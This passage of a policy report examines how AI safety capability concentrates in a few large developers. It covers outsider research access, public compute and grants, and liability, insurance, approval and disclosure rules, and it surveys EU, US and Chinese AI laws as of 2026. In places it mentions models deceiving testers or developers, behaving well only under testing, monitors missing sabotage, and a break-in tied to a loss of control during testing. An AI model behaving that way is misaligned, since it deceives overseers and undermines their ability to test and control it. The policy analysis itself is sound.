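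KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, examined other internal data, and found that the public version understated how much research was accelerating. A reader of the public version could have suspected this but couldn't have established it. The same limit may not apply to all safety claims, since anyone can test how a released model behaves.

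The claim that smaller developers can't copy the leaders' safety methods is mostly an inference. They can read the published papers, but they lack the fine-tuning data, the millions of user conversations that reveal rare faults, and the chips for repeated trials, so their versions probably work less well. A comparison of several developers that used the same published method with different resources would be good evidence. Smaller companies can still take some safety steps, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from its training data.

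The evidence partly supports the claim that research follows the companies' needs. Companies publish relatively little about some harms to people who aren't their customers, as described earlier. Strauss and colleagues add that academics who work with companies often need their approval to publish. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each receive far more citations for safety research than any of the six American universities in their sample, so the companies' choices influence what other researchers read and build on. But citations can also reflect good work, and these findings don't establish whether commercial needs or the researchers' own interests explain the choice of subjects.

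Scarce computing power can also delay the correction of mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to one feature of its training. About three years after the model came out, careful experiments showed that this feature mattered less than they had thought. If researchers similarly misunderstood why a safety method worked, developers might rely on the wrong part of it through several generations of models.

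The final step, that safety capability will become steadily more concentrated, is a prediction. It is plausible because revenue pays for chips, chips and unreleased models attract researchers, and better models now help with the research. If AI systems come to do most alignment research, a company with a million chips could run thousands of AI researchers while a university runs a few. Safety capability could also become less concentrated if cheap, capable models let small groups do work that once required a large staff.

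Concentration would be dangerous even if the leading companies were conscientious, because if only a company itself can test its models, nobody else can notice its mistakes. Whether having fewer developers makes the race safer is a separate question, on which the race models described earlier give different results.

### What outsiders can already do

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence that outsiders can do alignment research. Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune them, examine their internal states and publish the results without asking permission. The best of them trail the best closed models by months, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". An academic studying how deception appears inside a capable model can therefore use one close to last year's frontier.

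The usefulness of open models for alignment research depends on the question. If a danger is common to all large models, studying an open one may be nearly as good as studying the latest closed one. If it appears only above a certain level of ability, researchers won't see it in open models until months after companies have deployed more capable ones. Open weights also don't reveal the developer's training data or the tests it ran during development, and studying DeepSeek's model doesn't check whether OpenAI's is safe.

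Published methods also help. Since companies didn't have to publish them, their willingness to do so counts against the idea that secrecy always wins.

Outside evaluators fill another part of the gap. METR has published evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 that it carried out before their release, and it has publicly contradicted companies in its reviews. It runs on donations and takes no payment for this work, though KSL reports that companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. This support lets METR run experiments it might not otherwise be able to afford, but companies could withdraw it, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. There is no sign that this has softened METR's conclusions about Anthropic, but a less determined evaluator might be more careful not to offend companies.

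More access also creates more places where information can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's computers. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably ask how well an evaluator protects secrets before sharing model weights that a foreign government might want to steal.

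### When sharing spreads the danger

Ball and Hackemann object to treating alignment methods as something everyone should have, because the methods make a model behave as whoever controls it wants and work just as well for a censor. The technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a model's answers are acceptable, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and the chatbot's tone soon changed.

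Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They call for competition among models, better auditing, and more public education, and they want researchers to think more about how others could use their work. Their evidence also suggests that secrecy would come too late, because the governments and companies they worry about already have the basic methods.

Secrecy can even help a censor. Ball and Hackemann describe research showing that Western models give censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, probably because so much of the available Chinese text has already passed through state controls. A developer may not know this has happened. Outsiders are more likely to discover such distortions, deliberate or not, if they can inspect the training data and the rules a model was trained to follow. The censorship objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with new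 methods of control, but it also supports more openness about what developers have used them for.

The danger of spreading capabilities is harder to answer. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a CNAS projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $280 million today would cost $280,000 in five years, which a university department or a criminal gang could afford. Cheaper, smaller and open-weight models let many more people study AI, but they also put dangerous abilities beyond the reach of a regulator who watches only a few large data centres.

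Some knowledge is safer to share than the rest. A report that a monitoring system missed a certain kind of sabotage helps other developers fix their own systems, though the details may have to wait until they have done so. An explanation of how to double the speed of AI research mostly helps other developers build more capable models. Many methods, such as training on human feedback, fall in between. At present, the company that developed a method usually decides whether to release it, and it gains commercially from keeping its methods secret.

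### Public compute, grants and access rights

Governments can pay for some of what outsiders lack without regulating AI companies. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and other tools. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

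The $35 million award is modest compared with OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025, or $35 million about every 19 hours. Not all of the award will go on chips, but if it did, at $2 an hour each, it would keep about 2,000 H100s running for a year. That would still transform the work of a researcher who now has four older GPUs, and it would be plenty for many experiments in fine-tuning and interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

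Public computing power doesn't necessarily go to alignment research or to the researchers who have the least. The American resource supports AI research in general. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* suggests giving priority to interpretability, safety and security, which would make such a programme more relevant to alignment. On the older national systems, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time between 2014 and 2023. Researchers elsewhere may need help with applications and engineering as much as they need chips.

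Grants can pay for that help and for salaries. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing credits. A team that spent half of the largest grant renting H100s at about £1.50 an hour each could run 38 of them for a year and have £500,000 left for staff. That is a substantial budget for testing new alignment methods on open-weight models. Such grants also suit shared research that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

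Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the project's backers, and they provide money and computing power that the government would otherwise have to find. Companies are therefore helping to fund the search for alternatives to their own methods. That is less worrying if public officials choose the projects and researchers can publish without a company's approval.

General research funding has become harder to win. The National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Large programmes with short deadlines favour groups that already have partners and administrators. The US Department of Energy's $293 million call for AI research in science, which opened in March 2026, gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. A small group with an unusual idea about alignment might not finish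 its application in time.

Chips and grants don't give researchers the right to examine a closed model. A university with 10,000 H100s couldn't read the internal states of an unreleased Anthropic model or see OpenAI's incident reports. Some companies grant access voluntarily, and Amodei has promised outside evaluators a continuing presence at Anthropic. But a developer with a lot to hide has little reason to volunteer access, and when access is voluntary, the company decides what the public learns.

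Strauss and colleagues recommend that independent researchers get structured access to data about how AI systems behave in use, such as logs and records of failures. They think researchers and companies would need some protection from lawsuits, since the logs a company shares may be used as evidence against it. Users' privacy would also need protection, for the reasons given in the previous section.

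Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. This is a negotiating aim and gives nobody access yet. Legislatures may already have the power to compel disclosure without a new AI law. thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

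A legal right of access would work best if it varied with the sensitivity of the material. Vetted evaluators could examine weights and unreleased models on the company's premises, a regulator could read unredacted reports in confidence, and the public could see the conclusions along with a list of what the company had withheld and why. METR's arrangement with Anthropic already had some of these features. Mainly, the law would stop the company from refusing access or making the final decision on redactions.

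The case for a binding rule is therefore stronger for model access than for computing power. Public money can pay for chips and researchers, and those researchers can study open-weight models. But funding won't get them access to the internals of a closed model if the company refuses.

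## How each kind of rule changes a developer's incentives

A developer's incentive to make its models safer depends on how doing the work, or not doing it, affects its profits. A right to inspect the models doesn't by itself create that incentive. Some rules make developers pay for harm after it happens, some block sales until developers have taken precautions, and some subsidize the precautions. Each kind of rule requires a court, an insurer or an official to observe something different, and most reward compliance more reliably than new research.

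Suppose a safety project would cost a developer $1 billion and protect its models for five years. It would cut the annual chance of a disaster from 0.8% to 0.4%, and such a disaster would cost outsiders $100 billion. Over five years, the project would lower the chance of disaster by about 2 percentage points, an expected benefit to the public of $2 billion. It would also appeal to customers, adding $300 million to the developer's profits before counting the project's cost. If the developer never has to pay for harm to outsiders, it would lose $700 million on the project and so has no financial reason to go ahead.

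### Liability

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it has happened. A court has to establish who was harmed, how much they lost and which company caused it. Under a negligence rule, the court also has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the developer pays however careful it was.

The choice between these rules affects how much a developer gains from safety research. Cristian Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice tend to judge care by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A developer that does what its rivals do may then owe nothing for harm it causes, so it gains little from inventing a safer method. Under strict liability, any invention that prevents harm saves the developer money, though rivals can still copy it for free.

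Suppose the developer in the example is strictly liable and worth $20 billion. Because of the judgment-proof problem, its owners can lose only $20 billion of the $100 billion, so the project saves them 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million. With the $300 million from customers, the total benefit is $700 million, which is $300 million less than the project costs. A developer worth $35 billion would break even.

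Liability also works badly on a company that underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows this by analysing a tax equal to the harm a system turns out to cause, which works like full liability. If the developer and the public agree about the risks, the tax leads the developer to do what is best for everyone. If the developer is more optimistic than the public, it expects to pay less in tax than the public's estimate of the harm, and it releases systems that the public would rather it held back.

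For example, a release might earn $300 million but risk causing $10 billion in harm. The public puts the probability of that harm at 5%, so it expects a net loss of $200 million. The developer puts the probability at 1%, so it expects to pay $100 million in damages and still gain $200 million. The same optimism would weaken the case for the safety project, because a developer that thought the disaster a quarter as likely would value the avoided liability at $100 million instead of $400 million.

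### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a large, distant loss into a yearly premium. A company that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it voluntarily, so the law has to require coverage. If insurers charge careful companies less, a developer has a reason to take precautions even against losses it couldn't pay for itself.

The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only where the insurer's own efforts to prevent losses outweigh this tendency. Research on pollution gives some support to his view that this is more likely with catastrophes. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have sometimes increased the harm, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced it. An insurer facing a huge claim can't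 rely on learning from experience, so it inspects and models the risk in advance.

Trout contrasts two ways of writing the law:

| | Likely to achieve little | More likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | A wide range of harms, including small product faults | Named catastrophes, which the insurer can't exclude |
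| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Anyone, including the developer's own insurance subsidiary | A financially strong outside insurer, ideally a mutual |

Trout would bar developers from using subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a developer would in effect be paying premiums to itself. If the frontier developers jointly owned a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, they would all pay for its safety research and all benefit from it, so none could leave the cost to the others. Unlike most rules that penalise harm, insurance could therefore also pay for shared research. But Trout doesn't expect an insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products.

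The market won't supply this cover on its own. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few companies might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6–10% of the insured amount, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer by threatening them with a more expensive pool that the insurance industry would have to provide. American nuclear plants already buy cover from a specialist insurer that employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds.

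In the example, suppose the developer is strictly liable and must also buy $2 billion of insurance cover. At a rate of 10%, the premium is $200 million a year. If the insurer lowered the rate to 6% because of the safety project, the developer would save $80 million a year, or $400 million over five years. With the avoided liability and the extra profits, the total benefit would be $1.1 billion, just enough to make the project worth funding.

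That result depends on a generous premium discount. The project lowers the insurer's own expected losses by only $8 million a year (0.4% of $2 billion). If the insurer cut the premium by only that amount, the project would still be $260 million short of breaking even, and the law would have to require $15 billion of cover to close the gap. Insurance at Trout's suggested minimum therefore makes the project profitable only if the high premium mostly reflects uncertainty that the project would remove.

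An insurer also has to recognise good safety work. If it can't, it will set premiums by cruder measures, such as a company's size and the industries it serves, which may discourage risky business but don't reward care. It could still insist on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they make customers log in with more than a password. Insurers have priced the catastrophic risks they had thought about, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but they failed to foresee the September 11 attacks or the long business closures of the pandemic.

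Insurance could fail in a worse way if insurers find it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers hired lawyers who suppressed damaging information about their customers' security. Strict liability reduces this temptation because it leaves less to argue about in court, and Trout thinks insurance works much better alongside it.

### Testing and approval before release

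An approval rule makes a developer's income depend on evidence of safety, so it can influence even a developer that expects no disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage scheme. First, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the developer to a trial with a fixed number of users. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The trial may include experts who deliberately attack the system.

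The number of users matters because a larger trial is more informative but exposes more people to harm. In the model, the chance that a trial of n users produces useful information is (n/k)^α, where k is the number of users that would guarantee it and α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance rises. The best size for the trial is

n = k × (αRN/k)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of k. N is the whole population. R is the expected benefit per person of being able to release the system if the trial goes well, divided by the expected net harm of letting one more person use it now.

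Suppose the population is 100 million, a trial of a million users would guarantee useful information, and α is 0.5. If the regulator puts R at 0.01, the best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of being informative. An optimistic developer expects better results and less harm along the way, so it might put R at 0.02 and want a trial of a million users, four times as many.

A tax could correct this difference only if it were higher for more optimistic developers. But the regulator can't see what a developer believes, and the developer would save money by pretending to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs, because the regulator can set it using its own estimate of the risk. A limit also works when the developer couldn't pay for all the harm, and when users overlook harm to themselves, for instance from a system that exploits their lack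 of self-control.

The case against taxes applies only to the trial, which an ordinary tax per user can't regulate properly. After the trial, a regulator could stop a harmful release just as well by taxing away all the revenue, which would amount to a ban. The "best" outcome in the model is best according to the public's beliefs about the risk, so if the developer's optimism is correct, the scheme will delay or block useful products.

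Regulators have used similar schemes elsewhere. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since followed. Self-driving cars have had pilot programmes in restricted areas. In both cases officials could stop the trial if something went wrong. The scheme suits AI harms that appear early and stay small during a trial, such as bad advice or new kinds of fraud. It is less suitable for a model that behaves well only during testing or could do irreversible damage during the trial.

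In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer chooses the size of the trial, the price and whether to release, but not how much to spend on safety research. The example shows how approval could affect that spending. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion, and the regulator will refuse it unless the developer carries out the safety project. The developer then spends $1 billion to earn $5.3 billion, so the project is easily worth funding, even if the developer's owners think the danger is imaginary.

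The regulator must be able to tell whether the project has worked. If a $50 million substitute that protects nobody would pass the same test, the developer will prefer it. Requiring approval therefore gives the developer a reason to fund whatever research the test demands. The requirement can also be too costly. If the release would earn only $600 million, the developer would lose $100 million by doing the project and releasing the model, so it would drop the product instead.

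### Minimum standards

A minimum standard sets a requirement in advance for every company it covers, such as a maximum failure rate on a test. Companies lose money if they fall below the standard but gain nothing from the regulator by exceeding it. To set the standard, officials need a reliable measure of safety and a sensible level to require. Companies will usually meet it with methods they already have, so it encourages new research mainly when those methods are inadequate or expensive.

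A standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two agree beforehand how to divide the revenue. Across a wide range of settings, a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule.

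The creator's response could explain the result. Suppose that, without a rule, the creator brings a product's safety to 60 on a scale of 100 and the specialist adds 10. A new rule then requires the specialist to deliver at least 65. If the creator knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, it could stop at 40 and leave the specialist to add 25. The product would comply with the rule, but its safety would have fallen from 70 to 65.

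Laufer and colleagues find that stronger standards on both companies can improve safety and performance together, and leave both companies better off than with no rule. Each can commit to careful work because the law requires the other to do its share. Tsoy's analysis, described earlier, found that the provider doesn't cut its safety work when the law binds only its customers, so economists disagree about how likely such a rule is to backfire. Still, a rule that covers only the businesses using AI risks leading frontier developers to do less safety work, and covering the developers as well removes much of that risk.

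### Disclosure

A disclosure rule makes it harder to profit from hiding a danger. It might require a developer to publish test results or report serious incidents, and someone has to check that these disclosures are true and complete. According to the economic research that Trout reviews, companies tend to take less care when customers know less about a product's safety. Once companies can show customers how safe their products are, adding liability sometimes improves the outcome and sometimes does not.

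Disclosure helps outsiders less than it helps customers, because outsiders can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier. It mainly helps them by informing the people who enforce other rules. A victim can use an incident report to show that a developer was negligent, and an insurer can use test results to set a premium.

A developer that must publish every bad result, and may face lawsuits over it, has a reason to look for fewer. Suppose one developer runs ten tests and reports three faults, while another runs two tests and reports none. The second may look safer only because it knows less about its model. A law can reduce this problem by specifying which tests every developer must run. Such a law requires the measurements researchers need to improve safety methods, but it doesn't require anyone to fix the faults the tests reveal.

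### Licensed private regulators

Approval and standards both depend on officials who understand the technology, and governments have few of them. Leaving the details to industry lets companies decide how much risk to accept, which is a political decision. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a third arrangement, which they first published in 2019. A government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI system approves fraudulent transactions. It licenses private regulators, requires companies to hire one of them, and checks whether the regulators achieve the outcome. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators might oversee.

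Hadfield and Clark expect competition for business to encourage the private regulators to invent better ways of monitoring AI, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. The arrangement would therefore fund new research, though more into detecting bad behaviour than preventing it. Hadfield and Clark accept that it won't suit every situation.

Developers may hire whichever regulator is most lenient. Thorough regulators also have higher costs, so the government may have to pay them, and the form of the payment is critical. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this problem with a version of the race between careful and reckless developers described earlier. Each regulator is either thorough or lax. A thorough one spends one more unit of money and catches a reckless developer 60% of the time, while a lax one catches nobody. Developers see which kind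 they face before deciding how careful to be.

The government can pay a bounty for each reckless developer the regulator catches. Or it can pay for vigilance, which means that every regulator receives the payment but loses it if the government discovers a reckless developer that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's net income is:

| What developers do | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilance: thorough | Vigilance: lax |
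|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take care | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take care | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take care only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because developers that can see how thorough a regulator is will adjust their behavior. Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters recklessness, so it catches nobody and loses money. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 10 units, a thorough regulator would earn 5 while developers were reckless, but its income would return to −1 once they reformed. In the simulations, regulators learn to be lax and developers remain reckless.

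Paying regulators for vigilance rewards them for deterrence even when there are no violations to find. In the last row, a thorough regulator has a net gain as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. But if developers take care anyway, a lax regulator keeps the whole payment for doing nothing, so some regulators become complacent and reckless behaviour returns for a time.

Bounties also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. Under vigilance payments, few investors may want to own a private regulator, since it could lose its income over one missed fault. The government would also still need capable inspectors to find what private regulators missed.

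Bova and colleagues compare this market with a government that regulates developers directly and is always thorough. The government deters more reckless behaviour, but it also slows developers down when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Private regulators tend to give up in those cases because they can't earn the payment, and the paper counts their withdrawal as an advantage. It also finds that excessive regulation stops being an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough. The main advantage of private regulators therefore shrinks for the catastrophes that worry people most, unless they are also better at finding faults.

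### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a related model to compare punishing reckless developers with rewarding careful ones. The incentives come from rivals instead of a government. A careful developer can slow a reckless one down, for example by reporting its misconduct, or speed up another careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

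With the speed advantage of 1.5 used earlier and no penalties or rewards, caution spreads only when the risk of disaster exceeds 78%, though developers would collectively gain from it above 33%. A penalty strong enough to halt the reckless developer lets the developer imposing it prevail when the risk exceeds 33%, even if the penalty halts both. If a reward slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, caution still spreads only above 78%. If it slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3, that threshold falls to 44%.

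Penalties therefore work in more situations than rewards, including when they are inefficient. Unlike rewards, however, a strong penalty that is easy to impose also discourages fast development when the risk is low. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better once the risk is clearly high. The case for penalties looks stronger if harm to the public is also counted.

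Rewards in the model also work poorly because developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so few give it. A government could avoid this problem because it isn't competing in the race and wouldn't fall behind by paying for rewards.

### Paying for safety instead of requiring it

Arbel proposes such tax credits for the United States, where he sees little political support for new mandates. Tax credits don't restrict anyone, so they are easier to pass. They could also produce the knowledge legislators would need to write good rules later.

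His first proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. But the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit can't explain the whole increase in approvals.

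In the earlier example, a developer with no liability would need a credit covering 70% of the $1 billion project to make it worth funding, and a strictly liable developer would need 30%. Paying $300 million for a project worth $2 billion to the public would be good value. But the same 30% credit would give $600 million to a developer that already spent $2 billion a year on commercial alignment, perhaps without changing what it did. Limiting the credit to public-interest safety work, or to spending above a company's previous level, would reduce this waste.

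Tax officials would also have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, which Arbel calls the most serious objection. He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense. This underestimates the problem, because a company could claim the credit just by calling its planned capability work safety research.

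A second proposal would give businesses and individuals a tax credit, perhaps 10%, on what they spend on certified AI services. Customers would then have a reason to prefer services with precautions that mostly protect other people, which would give developers a commercial reason to do some public-interest safety work. The credit would also influence foreign developers that want American customers, much as American incentives for energy efficiency led manufacturers abroad to redesign their products. But the credit depends on trustworthy certification, and Arbel wants the certificate to cover properties such as resistance to deception, which researchers can't yet test reliably.

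Governments can also encourage safety work through their own purchases. Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", developers with strong safety records would receive priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. This would give companies a reason to do safety work that private customers ignore, if the officials awarding the contracts value it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, described earlier, shows that a government can use its contracts to press for fewer restrictions too.

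Arbel suggests encouraging companies to share inventions through patents that require the owner to license a safety method to everyone at a modest royalty. This would reward inventors, but copied training methods would still be hard to detect.

Arbel also wants a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He cites the Baldrige award for quality in American business, which carries no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by a government agency estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a federal programme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but employers that are already safe are the most likely to join, so the gap may be weak evidence of what recognition achieves.

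A medal comes after the research has succeeded, so it doesn't help a company pay for work that may fail. It could still influence researchers who care about their reputation, and publication would spread the winning methods. Arbel believes companies can't easily fake prestige, but he also proposes a public safety leaderboard, which would encourage developers to train for the test, as capability rankings already do.

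A developer that ignores all these rewards forgoes them but faces no other penalty. This is a serious gap in a race where the least careful company determines everyone's risk, and an approval rule is better suited to closing it.

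## Laws so far, their effects and the risk of entrenching large developers

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The binding rules that exist as of December 2026 mostly make developers document what they do about safety, though a few also require them to reduce the risk.

### What developers must do today

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act lets providers choose their methods, but a company that found its model deceiving testers and did nothing would struggle to argue that it had complied.

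These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. On paper, Europe therefore already has the kind of access right that outside researchers lack elsewhere.

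California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*, an overview of the American rules. Developers have to follow the framework they publish, but they largely decide what to promise in it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the approach behind the law "trust but verify". Because companies know the technology best, the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. The law is mainly supposed to produce information for better laws later.

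Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and California passed its own audit law in September 2026. Connecticut's narrower law covers whistleblowers and companies' internal channels for reporting risks.

China's rules regulate model behavior the most directly. Since August 2023, a developer that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The thousands of test questions described earlier are part of this system. Developers have to do alignment work to comply, since a model must refuse the prompts the system requires it to refuse before people can use it, but much of that work serves the government's control over speech.

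| Rule | In force | Does it require alignment work? | Does it require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, where reducing serious risks depends on it | Yes, mostly to regulators |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Yes, to the public and the state |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Only what the developer's own protocol promises | Yes, to the public and the state |
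| Illinois audits | 2028 | No, but an auditor checks compliance | Yes |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes, especially to control what models say | Yes, to regulators |

The California and European laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in about every nine minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.8 billion. California's law therefore has to rely much more on embarrassment and on developers' wish to stay on good terms with the state.

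### How the rules fit the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of event that supporters of these laws worry about, but it fits the laws' definitions badly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that California's and New York's definitions of a critical incident depend on actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The break-in injured nobody, and rebuilding some machines costs far less than the $1 billion at which California considers property damage catastrophic. California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, so OpenAI may have had to report the break-in on that ground, but it may equally have had no duty to report it.

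Europe's law has a different gap, because its duties apply to models on the European market and it largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. This matters for the break-in because one of the models involved was unreleased.

Even a bill written in response to the break-in might not cover it, because the breach began in a structured test. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

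Legislators could fix this by counting any loss of control as an incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, does so. Near misses are more common than disasters, and aviation has learned a great deal from them.

### Whether the laws have changed what companies do

The number of published safety frameworks is a misleading measure of SB 53's effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published theirs in 2023, before the law existed. The law is more likely to have affected what the frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the law had some influence, though the companies were also responding to more capable models.

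SB 53 lets a developer change its published framework as long as it publishes any major change and gives reasons. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in late February 2026, and it didn't prevent this. Requiring disclosure is better than letting companies drop commitments quietly, but the case is good evidence that a disclosure law won't hold a company to a promise once keeping it would hurt its business.

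Incident reports should eventually give better evidence. Developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The number of reports will still be hard to interpret. If it rises from five to twenty in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have started looking harder and reporting more honestly, and a fall would be just as ambiguous.

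Hiring is also a poor guide to a law's effect on safety work, since a company may hire people to write reports and answer regulators without adding any researchers who study deception by AI models. The argument about regulation depends on whether the law moves money and computing power into public-interest safety work, and outsiders mostly can't see whether it does.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, the clearest recent delay, was voluntary. Privacy law has a stronger record of delaying training, since Irish regulators got Meta to put off training on Europeans' posts for about a year. External audits are also starting voluntarily, under the White House accord, before Illinois requires them. The companies may have signed the accord partly to discourage Congress from passing a stricter law, in which case the prospect of legislation deserves some of the credit.

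Much of this uncertainty exists because the laws are new. Researchers could learn more by comparing developers just above and just below a law's size threshold, before and after the law took effect. If only the larger developers improved their testing, the law would be the most likely reason. But there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

The evidence so far suggests that binding rules have made safety work more visible and probably made some of it more thorough. It is too early to conclude that these rules have made developers do much more alignment research, or that they cannot do so.

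### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026, without waiting for a new statute. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This enforcement came after the harm, about four months after the break-in.

The suit weakens the claim that no law applies to AI companies. If California wins, every developer will have a financial reason to isolate its test systems better, including developers that never signed a pledge or published a framework. The court may also have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which would help companies understand what the law requires.

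But the case exists because the victim noticed the attack, which did limited damage that the company could repair. A lawsuit four months later is a reasonable response to that kind of harm, but it would be no remedy if a model had killed thousands of people. The suit is still undecided, so for now it is evidence that a state is willing to enforce existing law, but not that existing law is enough.

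### Three federal proposals

Three bills in Congress would go well beyond the state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a common design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer needs before it can release a model:

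| Bill | Who tests the model | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meeting safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval for each model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard, though the government can block a dangerous model |

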